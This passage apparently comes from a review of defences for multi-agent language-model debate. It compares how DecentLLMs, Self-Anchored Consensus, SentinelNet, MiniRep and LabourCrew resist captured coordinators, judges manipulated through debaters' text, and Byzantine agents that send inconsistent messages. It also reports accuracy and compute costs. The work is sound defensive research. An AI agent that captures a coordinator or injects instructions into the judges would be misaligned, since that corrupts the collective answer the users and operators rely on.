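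The coordinator is hard to remove completely. DecentLLMs spreads the judge's work over several evaluators, so capturing one of them is not enough to control the answer, whereas in MADBench a captured orchestrator always gave the attacker's answer. But the user has to trust that most evaluators are honest. Self-Anchored Consensus and SentinelNet protect each agent separately, but someone still has to collect and count the agents' answers.

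The remaining coordinators also differ in how exposed they are to attack. The program that counts typed moves never reads an argument, so a debater can't use one to give it instructions. MiniRep and LabourCrew use models that read the debaters' text, so an attacker can try to manipulate them through it. Most of these systems also assume that every agent sees the same messages. DecentLLMs instead uses signed messages and a broadcast procedure to handle agents that send different messages to different peers, the problem behind the classical Byzantine bound.

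In trials that measured accuracy without an attack, the defences usually lowered it only slightly or even raised it. But the gains come partly from extra resources, such as MiniRep's trained verifier and the known answers behind the typed moves. The defences can also need much more computation. Seven agents using Self-Anchored Consensus for six rounds make 91 model calls, compared with seven for a plain vote, because each agent must score its neighbours and then revise its answer in every round.
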